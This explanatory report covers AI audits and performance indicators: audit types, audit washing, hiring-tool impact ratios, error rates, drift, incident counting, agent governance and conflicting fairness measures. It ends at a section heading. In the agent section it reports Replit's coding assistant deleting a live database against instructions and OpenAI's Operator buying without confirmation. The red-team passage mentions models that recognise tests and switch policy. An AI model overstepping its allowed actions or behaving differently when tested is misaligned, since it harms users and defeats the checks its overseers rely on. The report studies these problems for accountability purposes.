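# Internal audits and performance indicators for AI systems, and whether audits make AI more trustworthy

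## What AI audits and performance indicators are, and what counts as success

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of how an organisation builds and runs one, against written requirements set in advance. Performance indicators are numbers the organisation tracks between audits, such as how often the system is wrong, how often it breaks, and how it treats different groups of people. Accountants, aircraft makers and medical-device firms have relied on both practices for decades, and AI developers adopted them fairly recently. The hope is that regular measurement and auditing will make an organisation's AI behave better. Whether they do is an empirical question, but it is surprisingly hard to formulate well.

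The company pymetrics, for example, sells employers a tool for screening job applicants. Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games, and a model trained for the position scores each of them between 0 and 1. Anyone below 0.5 gets a "do not recommend", and a hiring manager is then unlikely to look at them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions. One indicator for such a tool is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign if the gap is also too large to put down to chance. Across all positions together, the tool recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The resulting ratio of 0.90 passes, and it agrees with what pymetrics's own researchers had published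 earlier.

US guidelines apply job by job, though. When Bommasani and colleagues calculated the ratio for each position separately, 10.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions had received about a quarter of all applications from Black candidates. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' plain-language account for Stanford HAI, uses warehouse and finance jobs to explain how pooling positions can hide adverse impact. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each kind of job. The tool recommends 70 Black and 60 white applicants for the warehouse, but 35 Black and 60 white applicants for finance. The pooled ratio is 52.5% over 60%, or 0.875, while the finance ratio is 35% over 60%, or 0.58.

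An auditor would write up that finance job as a finding. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which sets the profession's standards, defines a finding in its *Glossary Comparison* (2024) as a gap between the evaluation criteria and the condition of whatever is under review. Here the criterion is 0.8 for each position and the condition is 0.58. Remediation means that a named person changes the model by a set date, and someone then reruns the calculation to see whether the change worked. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, saw such repairs when it audited makers of recruitment tools in 2023 and 2024. *AI tools in recruitment* (ICO, 2024) reports that some providers had reduced the weight of data points that worsened bias, or removed them.

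### Who does the auditing

From here on, "internal audit" means a structured check by an organisation's own staff who did not build or run the system. In a commissioned audit, the organisation chooses and pays an outside auditor. In an external audit, the auditors have no contract with the organisation and are usually researchers, journalists or regulators.

The pymetrics tool has been through something close to each kind of audit. The company's researchers analysed it themselves. Outside academics were then contracted to examine its code, and published the work with several pymetrics employees as co-authors. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the auditing field, reports that other researchers protested in an open letter when the company marketed the result as a "third-party audit". The study by Bommasani and colleagues is nearest to an external audit, but it isn't fully external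 because the researchers signed a data-use agreement with confidentiality terms, though the agreement gave pymetrics no power to edit, restrict or veto the research.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) argues for internal auditing, pointing out that internal auditors can see training data and intermediate models that companies guard as trade secrets, and can step in before launch. But they work for the company whose product they are judging. An external audit "adds independence and loses access", according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Commissioned auditors can get access by contract, but the client decides whether to hire them again.

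Papers on AI auditing define "internal" and "third-party" differently. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) calls any auditor with a contract "internal", including hired consultancies and even the "independent auditors" for whom the EU's Digital Services Act provides. Much of what it says about internal audits therefore concerns commissioned audits in the sense used here. *Who Audits the Auditors?* uses "third-party" for an auditor with no contract, while *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) applies it to anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, this could include an employee of the same company. Because the labels are inconsistent, it is safer to check who paid whom than to rely on them.

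### How an audit differs from testing, monitoring and impact assessment

Birhane and colleagues define an audit as an independent assessment of a specific target against stated expectations, aimed at accountability. By "independent" they mean that the auditors operate separately from the engineers, so employees can qualify as auditors.

Ordinary testing lacks that distance, because the team that built the system measures it, usually to make it work better by the team's own standards. Raji and colleagues borrow an example from environmental studies, in which a power plant runs with perfect reliability while it pollutes the river. A quality test measures the plant's output, whereas an audit checks the plant against what its owner has promised or the law demands, which may be something the engineers never thought to measure. Many so-called audits are arguably tests. *A Chain Is Only as Strong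 as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI systems with several interacting parts, makes this criticism of most of the audits it covers, because the auditors were seldom independent and seldom worked to a settled standard. The review also expects auditors to come from outside the organisation. That would settle the value of internal audits by definition, so the looser criterion of Birhane and colleagues is better for asking whether they work.

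Monitoring is the routine tracking of a live system by the people who operate it. It is continuous or nearly so, whereas audits happen periodically and can examine the monitoring itself.

An impact assessment is a forecast in which an organisation records, ideally before launch, who its system might harm and what it will do to address that harm. An audit can check whether the forecast is complete and up to date. One company that the ICO audited made game-based assessments and had completed an impact assessment for every component. The audit found that some questions were answered "N/A" and that nobody had reviewed the documents since 2019, despite several significant changes to the tool, so they described an older version of the product.

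A regulator's report on AI is not necessarily an audit. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (2026) draws on voluntary accounts from more than 30 employers of how they use automated hiring, and the regulator states that the findings do not come from an audit or investigation.

### Four words for indicators

A key performance indicator, or KPI, is a measurement with a defined formula, a data source, an owner and a target. For example, a KPI for a hiring tool's fairness could be the share of positions with an impact ratio of at least 0.8, calculated monthly from recommendation logs and applicants' self-reported race. The head of data science would own it, and the target would be 100%. The claim "Our tool is fair" is not a KPI because it has none of these elements.

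A key risk indicator is a measurement meant to warn that harm is becoming more likely, with a level that triggers action. In hiring, one such indicator could be the share of applicants who don't state their race. As that share rises, the impact ratio is calculated from fewer people, and a real disparity can grow unnoticed. In the pymetrics data, the share was about 60%. For developers of the most capable models, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) treats the level of a model's capabilities as the most important risk indicator. It pairs risk indicators with key control indicators, which measure whether safeguards are strong enough to keep the risk tolerable once a trigger level is reached.

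A process indicator measures whether governance work happened, and an outcome indicator measures what the system does to people or operations. A KPI can be either. The ICO made 296 recommendations to makers of recruitment tools, who accepted 97% in full and the rest in part. That 97% is a process indicator because it records what companies agreed to do, and it would be the same even if no applicant were treated differently afterwards. The impact ratio for a finance job is an outcome indicator, and so is a system's error rate by group. Process indicators are easy to collect and tend to look good, which is a reason to be a little suspicious of a scorecard that contains only process indicators.

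### Trust and trustworthiness

Trustworthiness is how reliably, safely and fairly a system behaves in use. Trust is how willing people are to rely on the system, whether or not it deserves it. An audit can change either one without changing the other.

US forensic laboratories use software to estimate how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect. Before using it on real cases, a laboratory must run its own validation study, and a 2020 standard called ASB 018 sets out what the study should contain. The study is meant to show where the software fails so that the laboratory does not use it there. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) read five of these studies, which they treat as audits. All five could pass as compliant, but none set limits on the software's use based on the errors observed. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, a federal court counted compliance with such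 standards in favour of admitting one program's output as evidence. This kind of compliance raises trust without changing the software. Using a weak or narrow audit in this way, to give a system credibility it has not earned, is usually called audit washing.

An internal audit can also improve a system without giving people more reason to trust it. Suppose pymetrics's own auditors found the finance model with the ratio of 0.58, had it retrained until the ratio reached 0.9, and never published the report. Applicants would get a fairer tool but have no new reason to trust it. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible, partly because organisations rarely publish the results.

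The auditing profession leans slightly toward trust over trustworthiness. The IIA defines assurance, the main service auditors sell, as a statement intended to increase stakeholders' confidence. An audit can fully achieve that with a board of directors without any change to the AI system. In this report, success means making AI more trustworthy, which surveys of how people feel about audited AI can't measure.

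### The chain from measurement to lasting improvement

For an audit to make a system better by finding something wrong with it, five things have to go right in order.

1. The indicator measures the right thing. The pooled impact ratio did not.
2. The audit detects the problem. Several recruitment-tool makers in the ICO audits guessed applicants' ethnicity from their names and then tested for bias using the guesses. The indicator may have been sound, but data that poor could let a real disparity through.
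3. Someone with the power to act learns of it. Raji and colleagues stress the need to identify these decision makers, since audit results are often ambiguous and easy to leave lying. *Data Patching* (2026) likewise lists an accountable actor, someone who can explain or respond to a problem, among the things accountability requires.
4. The problem is fixed. For internal audits this is the murkiest step, because, as *Who Audits the Auditors?* observes, there is little transparency about whether companies carry out their own auditors' recommendations.
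5. The fix lasts. Findings can stop applying once a developer updates the system. The pymetrics business adds a twist, since the company trains a classifier for each client from the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role. Repairing one model does nothing for the next.

The chance that an audit improves a system by this route is a product:

$$P(\text{lasting improvement}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5$$

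Each $p$ is the probability that a link holds, given that the earlier ones held. In an organisation that seems well run, where each of the five links holds 80% of the time, the product is $0.8^5$, or about 0.33. If any link has a probability of zero, the product is also zero. For example, an honest and capable audit team that is given the pooled ratio of 0.90 will report no finding. The problem then goes unfixed because the managers who would have acted at once never learn of it.

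*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI developers, suggests that companies may invest in better safeguards earlier simply because they expect a review. This deterrent effect bypasses part of the chain because it doesn't require the audit to find anything. It still depends on the first link, because people prepare for what they expect the auditor to measure, and presumably on a belief that a bad result would have consequences.

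### What would show that audits work

Kim and colleagues set the bar in the right place. They define the effectiveness of an evaluation method as the extent to which one can establish a causal relationship between its use and its desired effects. For audits, that takes an outcome indicator measured before and after, on the audited systems and on similar systems that nobody audited. The estimate is the difference between the two changes:

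$$\text{effect} = (A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}) - (U_{\text{after}} - U_{\text{before}})$$

where $A$ is the indicator for audited systems and $U$ the same indicator for unaudited ones. Say the share of positions with adverse impact falls from 18% to 10% among audited hiring tools, and from 17% to 12% among comparable unaudited tools (the figures are invented). A simple before-and-after study would credit the audits with 8 percentage points. The comparison leaves 3. The other 5 came from something that touched everyone, perhaps better training methods or a frightening lawsuit.

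Without measurements from before the audit, a researcher can't tell whether audits make companies careful or careful companies buy audits. Without an unaudited group, the researcher may credit the audit with an improvement that came from a general trend or from chance. Chance matters here because organisations tend to audit systems that have just looked bad, and a system that has had an unusually bad month will on average have a better one next, even without an audit. Random assignment deals with most of these problems, if researchers can arrange it. The follow-up must also run past the next few updates of the system to test the fifth link.

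A study of whether audits make AI systems more trustworthy has to measure unaudited systems too, but measuring a system against a standard is most of an audit. The researchers therefore have to keep those results from the operators until the study ends, which becomes hard to defend if the results show that people are being harmed.

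## Measuring operational performance: accuracy, drift, reliability and incidents

Comparing audited and unaudited systems requires measures of how well each system does its job. Most of these operational indicators are simple ratios. When they mislead, the cause is usually a problem in the underlying data, such as uncounted cases or outcomes that have not yet been observed.

### Error rates and calibration

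A false positive is a case that a system flags wrongly, and a false negative is one that it misses. Suppose a bank has 10,000 borrowers and its model flags 1,000 of them as likely to default within a year. When the year is over, 500 people have defaulted, and the model had flagged 300 of them. It therefore missed 200 defaulters and flagged 700 people who paid:

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{700}{9{,}500} \approx 7.4\% \qquad \text{false negative rate} = \frac{200}{500} = 40\%$$

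The denominators are everyone who paid and everyone who defaulted. Overall accuracy is 91%, which sounds respectable, except that a model that flagged nobody would score 95%. For rare events, then, accuracy is a poor KPI, and the two error rates need separate lines on the scorecard. They also need reading together, since the bank could bring false negatives down to zero by flagging everybody. And a low false positive rate doesn't mean that most flags are right. Here seven out of ten flagged borrowers paid. (Both rates can also differ between groups of people, which is a matter for the next section.)

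Many models produce a probability instead of a flag. Such a model is calibrated if, among the borrowers to whom it gives a 20% chance of default, about 20% do default. To measure this, an analyst sorts cases into bins by predicted probability and averages the gaps between prediction and reality, weighted by the size of each bin:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b\right|$$

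where $n_b$ of the $N$ cases fall in bin $b$, $\bar{c}_b$ is the average prediction there and $\bar{y}_b$ the observed rate. Say the model gives 800 borrowers a 2% chance of default and another 200 a 20% chance. It predicts 16 + 40 = 56 defaults, and 56 people default, so the total is exactly right. But 32 of them come from the first group (4%) and 24 from the second (12%). The calibration error is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.032, and a bank that priced loans on these predictions would undercharge one group and overcharge the other.

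If 5.6% of borrowers default, a model that gives every borrower a 5.6% chance of default is perfectly calibrated but can't tell borrowers apart. The ability to tell them apart is called discrimination, and it can be measured as the share of defaulter–payer pairs in which the model gave the defaulter the higher probability. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), reflects both calibration and discrimination. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that recent language models were noticeably better calibrated about their own success than earlier ones, but on one of two test sets they were no better at telling their successes from their failures.

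### When the right answer comes late or never

The bank had to wait a year for those error rates, and they cover only the applicants it approved. If the bank turns someone down, nobody finds out whether that person would have repaid, so no one can count the false positives, which are the good borrowers it refused. Hiring tools have the same gap. A bank could estimate its false positives by lending to a small random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse, though it would lose money on some of them.

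In the meantime, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, banks check whether current customers still resemble those in the data behind the model. This is a check for drift, a change over time in a system's inputs, or in how they relate to correct outputs, that can make earlier tests misleading. The standard measure is the population stability index (PSI). The analyst sorts an attribute such as income into bins and compares the actual share of customers in each bin now, $a_i$, with the share expected from the original data, $e_i$:

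$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

Suppose the original customers were 30% low-income, 40% middle-income and 30% high-income, and this year's are 20%, 40% and 40%. The low-income bin contributes (0.2 − 0.3) × ln(0.2/0.3) ≈ 0.041, the middle bin contributes 0, and the high-income bin contributes (0.4 − 0.3) × ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.029. The index is the sum of these, about 0.07. No term can be negative, so a fall in one bin's share never cancels a rise in another's.

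As a rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 indicates a negligible change. Du Pisanie and colleagues give 0.25 as the threshold for a major shift, whereas *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, gives 0.2. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that these conventional thresholds are hard to justify statistically.

Drift alarms can also go badly wrong with small samples. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with no drift and an alarm level of 0.2. With 50 cases a day, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 cases it did so on 1.6 days on average, and with 300 or more it raised none. These false alarms come from sampling noise. With ten bins and a large reference sample, chance alone produces an index of roughly 9/n for n cases, which is 0.18 at 50 cases and 0.045 at 200. A small hospital that checks for drift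 every day would do better to pool a few weeks of patient data.

A high index doesn't show that the model has got worse. In the example above, the applicants got richer, and the predictions may be as good as ever. The model can also get worse while the index stays near zero. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that in an economic downturn, customers whose incomes and ages look unchanged may be less able to pay, and the predictions are then wrong.

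Once outcomes are known, the organisation can monitor errors directly, but someone still has to decide how large a change should set off an alarm. *KAISEN* (2026) tested alarm thresholds for clinical risk models by tracking a performance gap between patients with Medicaid or no insurance and those with commercial insurance. Doubling the threshold cut false alarms more than five-fold, but a degraded model then scored about 3,400 patients before the alarm, up from about 1,800. The monitor in *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) reacts to any shift in calibration, including an improvement, so a person has to check what changed.

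### Availability, overrides and incident rates

Availability is the share of time a system is up. A target of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days. For response time, a high percentile is more useful than the mean. If 98 of 100 requests take one second and two take a minute, the mean is only 2.2 seconds, while the 99th percentile is 60. Neither indicator measures whether the answers are correct. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) discusses the case of Air Canada's chatbot, which was evidently running when it gave wrong information about bereavement fares.

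The override rate is the share of a system's decisions that a person reverses. A falling rate can mean either that the system has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking its decisions. The nearest equivalent in tests of self-driving cars is the disengagement, an exit from autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analysed the disengagements that four companies reported from California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had 224 and Zoox had 58, but Waymo's cars had driven much farther. Zoox had 0.593 disengagements per 1,000 miles, about seven times Waymo's rate of 0.083.

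The miles here are the exposure, and an incident rate needs one too:

$$\text{incident rate} = \frac{\text{number of incidents}}{\text{exposure}}$$

Exposure can be measured in miles, hours of work or, for software agents, tool calls. Public collections of AI incidents rarely record exposure, so people can use them to learn what goes wrong but not how often.

Trends also need careful interpretation. Waymo's disengagement rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but its monthly counts varied more than a simple model of chance would predict. After correcting for this, Pan and colleagues could not distinguish the decline from zero, and they concluded that it was more honest to keep monitoring than to report progress. Disengagement counts also leave out dangerous driving in which nobody takes over.

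### What zero incidents proves

Suppose a system goes through 3,000 independent trials without an incident. If its true incident rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{3000}$. That chance only drops to 5% when $p$ reaches about 0.1%, so at the usual 95% confidence level the true rate could still be 0.1%. For any reasonably large number of trials $n$,

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

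because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three. For a system that makes a million decisions a year, 0.1% is 1,000 incidents.

Drug-safety researchers plan studies around the rule. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of a painkiller in 1,250 patients, where finding no liver problems would have put the true rate below 2.4 per 1,000. With few trials, the limit is much higher. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports zero false admissions among 20 components and correctly states the upper limit as 13.9%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 150 of the 3,000 trials involved patients over 80, the upper limit for those patients is 2%, though the true rate may be far lower.

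This assumes that the trials were independent and that somebody would have noticed an incident. Testing 3,000 rewordings of one request does not amount to 3,000 independent trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that whenever a study reports "zero events", reviewers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many people they followed, and for how long. A company that counts incidents from customer complaints is likely to undercount them.

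*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that, for any fixed number of trials, there is a harm rate below which a clean result is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. The problem is worse if the model can recognise a test and switch to one cautious policy, because extra trials then mostly reveal more about that policy. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives testers an upper bound on the chance that the next input will produce a kind of failure they haven't yet seen, so they can stop testing once the bound is low enough. In its basic form, the method assumes that inputs in use come from the same distribution as those in testing, and drift can make that assumption false.

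### Why an average hides unreliability

A language model can get the same question right once and wrong the next time. Take two systems that each succeed in 80% of attempts at 100 tasks. The first solves 80 tasks every time and fails the other 20 every time. The second has an 80% chance on every task. Their averages are identical, but users can learn to keep those 20 tasks away from the first system, whereas they have to check everything the second one does. Rabanser and colleagues capture the difference with a measure of outcome consistency:

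$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

where $\hat{p}_t$ is the success rate over repeated runs of task $t$, and $T$ is the number of tasks. The first system scores 1 and the second 0.36. A system that always failed would also score 1, so consistency only makes sense next to accuracy. When they ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task, consistency was modest throughout, and overall reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

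Newer models do well on average but still answer inconsistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when a family counted only if they answered all four variants correctly four times each. Gaps between models also widened. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points when all 16 answers had to be right.

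GPT-6.2 Astra answered 92% of questions correctly on all 16 tries. Given its single-try score of 97.8%, that figure would be only about 70% if its errors were spread evenly and at random ($0.978^{16} \approx 0.70$). It is higher because the errors cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes. Asking several times and taking the majority answer could help only with the second half.

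Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, so the 86% doesn't predict results in ordinary use. They also didn't give people the 16-answer test. People got about 91% of the original questions right on single tries, so presumably they would make mistakes on it too. The method is more useful to a company than the score. A company can run realistic tasks several times with small changes in wording and report the share of tasks with no failures.

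Averages are still useful for comparing models, even when they are a poor guide to whether a particular job will go right. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), only 79% of individual tests gave the same verdict in all three repeats, but the models' average scores hardly changed between repeats.

### Indicators for AI agents

An AI agent acts through tools, for example to edit files, issue refunds or buy things. The obvious indicator is the share of tasks it completes, but that leaves out what it did along the way. Rabanser and colleagues recall that Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and that OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Good behaviour can also lower the completion rate. Pan and colleagues would count an agent as reliable when it stops and hands a doubtful case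 to a person, although the task remains unfinished.

Unauthorised actions therefore need their own indicator. Rabanser and colleagues use two, the share of tasks without a violation and the average severity of violations, with weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. They calculate risk by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks therefore has the same risk, 0.01, as one that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks, even though the first might mishandle some refunds while the second might wipe databases. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging can hide rare disasters. Multiplying probability by severity can hide them too, so it is better to report the two numbers separately.

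Other indicators concern an organisation's whole collection of agents. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) argue in *Who Governs the Machine?* that most organisations can't say what their AI systems have access to or who is responsible for them. For hospitals, Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, first posted in January 2026, propose seven indicators:

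- the share of agents with a named owner in a central registry
- the median time to revoke an agent's credentials after it retires or its duties change
- the share of tool calls with a recorded decision to allow or deny them
- the number of orphan agents, which run without an active owner or approval
- the share of workflows that use only the minimum necessary patient data
- the share of agents operating outside their approved configuration
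- the rate of agent-related incidents

Only the last is clearly an outcome indicator. The first covers only registered agents, so it misses any agent that somebody set up without telling anyone. A hospital could have an owner for every registered agent and not know about the others. The median revocation time can leave out the worst cases, since credentials that nobody ever revoked have no revocation time. Reporting the age of the oldest credential still active for a retired agent would help. Kurtz and Krawiecka prefer to avoid the problem by granting access for a single task and revoking it automatically when the task ends.

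Prakash and colleagues had no hospital data, so they tested the indicators only by simulating three invented hospitals over six months. In the simulation, their governance framework cut incidents by 56% to 63% compared with no governance. But they assumed that their framework would catch 78–92% of problems and that a generic alternative would catch 25–50%, so its advantage over that alternative came largely from those assumptions.

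The paper also tested whether a high share of orphan agents in one month goes with more incidents in the next, as a key risk indicator should. The correlation was 0.60 in the medium-sized hospital and a little over 0.4 in the small one, but about −0.5 in the large one, where a higher share went with fewer incidents. Before relying on this indicator, a hospital would need to know whether a high share signals more incidents or fewer.

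## Measuring ethical performance: fairness, explanation and redress

People broadly agree on what it means for a system to be down or for a prediction to be wrong. They agree much less about what it means for a system to be fair. Before an organisation can track fairness, it has to turn a principle into a number, and each step leaves something out. For a tool that recommends job applicants, the steps might look like this:

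| Step | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Applicants should have a fair chance whatever their sex | Other duties to applicants, such as honesty and respect |
| Harm to avoid | Suitable women miss out on jobs | Women whom the advert put off applying |
| Measurable stand-in | The tool recommends women less often than men | Whether the people it rejected were suitable |
| Formula | Women's recommendation rate divided by men's | How many people the gap affects, and why it exists |
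| Data | Recommendation logs matched to applicants' stated sex | Everyone who left the question blank |

Measuring a stand-in instead of the harm itself probably loses the most information. Recommendation rates include both suitable and unsuitable applicants, so a gap between men and women can come from a biased tool, real differences between the applicants, or both.

Whether employers should collect data on sex and race is a political question. Greene (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against workplace discrimination, voted in July 2026 to propose dropping a 60-year-old requirement that larger employers report their workers' sex and race. One of the agency's arguments was that the requirement may promote discrimination. The requirement covers employees,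 not applicants, so dropping it wouldn't stop anyone from checking a hiring tool for bias. But the same argument could also apply to applicant records, which are needed to compare how a tool treats different groups.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Under the four-fifths rule, a selection rate less than four-fifths of the highest group's, meaning an impact ratio below 0.8, counts as evidence of adverse impact. US agencies adopted the rule in guidelines in 1978, and the official text (EEOC, 2024) includes exceptions. A smaller gap can still be adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged some groups from applying. A larger gap may not be adverse impact if it is based on small numbers and could easily be due to chance.

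The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb that helps regulators decide where to look. Failing it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find unlawful discrimination, as Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) explain in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*. A court must first decide which population to use for comparison. If few of the firefighters serving Brooklyn are women, the right comparison might be with the women of Brooklyn or with those of all New York City. The employer can then argue that the job requires the practice, but that defence can fail if a less discriminatory alternative would have worked. Popular software for fairness testing reduces this analysis to one ratio and labels it "disparate impact", the name of the whole body of law.

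The ratio also depends on which outcome it compares. If a tool selects 2% of men and 1% of women, the impact ratio is 0.5. But the same tool rejects 98% of men and 99% of women, so the ratio of rejection rates is close to 1.

The guidelines may not last much longer. In June 2026, the Justice Department concluded in an opinion that their approach conflicts with Title VII, the main US statute on job discrimination. A group of former EEOC leaders called the opinion "legally flawed", according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. On 31 July, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) removed references to the guidelines from federal hiring rules, as NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* reports. The EEOC has sent a proposed withdrawal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact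 Guidance*, and the National Law Review gives January 2027 as the planned effective date. If the guidelines were withdrawn, Title VII would stay in force, and New York City's yearly bias audits of hiring tools would still require impact ratios.

### How much a ratio can prove

Suppose a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 96 of 400 women. The rates are 30% and 24%, and the ratio is exactly 0.80, which just meets the rule. With one woman fewer it would be 0.79. These applicants are only a sample of the people the tool will judge over time, so the ratio has a margin of error, which analysts usually calculate on a logarithmic scale:

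$$SE = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{96} - \tfrac{1}{400} + \tfrac{1}{300} - \tfrac{1}{1000}} \approx 0.101$$

$$0.80 \times e^{\pm 1.96 \times 0.101} \approx 0.66 \text{ to } 0.98$$

This 95% interval lies entirely below 1, so the gap between men and women is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the interval extends well above and below 0.8, so the data are not enough to determine whether the tool meets the rule. A scorecard that shows only "0.80, pass" leaves out both facts.

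With very small groups the ratio is nearly useless. If the tool selects 30 of 100 men and 2 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.19 to 2.4. Selecting one more woman would raise the ratio to 1.00. The EEOC's guidelines suggest looking at a longer period, or at the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere. Pooling several months of applicants for one job is fairly safe, but pooling different jobs can make the ratio misleadingly high, as happened with pymetrics.

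Comparing many groups also produces false alarms. If six groups of 100 applicants each have a true selection rate of 30%, the highest observed rate will average about 36% and the lowest about 24% by chance alone. The lowest impact ratio will then be about 0.68, even though the tool treats everyone alike. With only two groups, it would be about 0.84.

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) admit to a version of this mistake in *AgentFairBench*, which tests whether AI agents treat people differently according to their names. In an early draft, they divided the spread across six groups by the difference between two repeat runs, got a ratio of about 2.4, and took it as evidence of substantial disparity. But even when there is no disparity, a six-group spread averages about 2.25 times a two-run difference. They now compare spreads across equal numbers of groups and runs, and shuffle the group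 labels to see how often chance produces a pattern as strong as the one they observed.

### Why fairness measures conflict

The gap in true positive rates, unlike the impact ratio, takes account of who was suitable. Barach (2026) defines it in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* as the disadvantaged group's rate minus the advantaged group's, where

$$\text{true positive rate} = \frac{\text{suitable people selected}}{\text{all suitable people}}$$

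If a hiring tool selects 60 of 80 suitable women and 80 of 100 suitable men, the gap is 75% − 80%, or −5 percentage points. This gap is hard to measure in practice because employers rarely learn which of the people they rejected were suitable, just as banks rarely learn which of the borrowers they refused would have repaid.

Even with perfect records, the measures can pull against each other. Say 50 of 100 applicants in group A are suitable, but only 20 of 100 in group B. These shares are the groups' base rates. A tool selects 80% of the suitable people and 20% of the unsuitable people in each group:

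| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable people selected | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Unsuitable people selected | 10 of 50 | 16 of 80 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% |
| Share of those selected who are suitable | 80% | 50% |

The tool makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups, so the gap in true positive rates is zero. But group B's impact ratio is 0.64, and a recommendation is much less reliable for someone from group B. The employer could fix the reliability problem by turning away 12 of the 16 unsuitable people it selected from B. Unsuitable applicants would then have a 20% chance of selection in A but 5% in B, and the impact ratio would fall to 0.40.

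A better model doesn't remove the conflict. If $b$ is a group's base rate, $t$ the true positive rate and $f$ the false positive rate,

$$\text{selection rate} = t\,b + f\,(1-b)$$

When $t$ and $f$ are the same for both groups, the groups' selection rates differ by $(t-f)(b_A-b_B)$, which here is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The difference disappears only if the base rates are equal or if $t = f$, which would mean the tool can't tell suitable people from unsuitable ones. A perfect tool would select 50 people from A and 20 from B, and so fail the four-fifths rule badly.

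Base rates often differ between groups. In the two datasets Barach uses, 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women had a high income, and 52.3% of Black defendants and 39.1% of the comparison group reoffended within two years.

Someone therefore has to choose a fairness measure, and the choice depends on whose losses matter most and how reliable the records are. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) chose different measures for two models. For one that predicts reoffending, they compared how often it flagged each racial group, ignoring who was recorded as reoffending, because re-arrest records reflect a history of racial bias in policing. For one that predicts who already has public health insurance, they compared error rates, because wrongly assuming that someone is covered could deprive that person of help. Calculations can show the losses under each measure but cannot settle which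 losses are acceptable. An organisation should record its choice and its reasons before it sees any results, because otherwise it can adopt whichever measure its tool passes.

### Where to measure: Barcelona's employment agency

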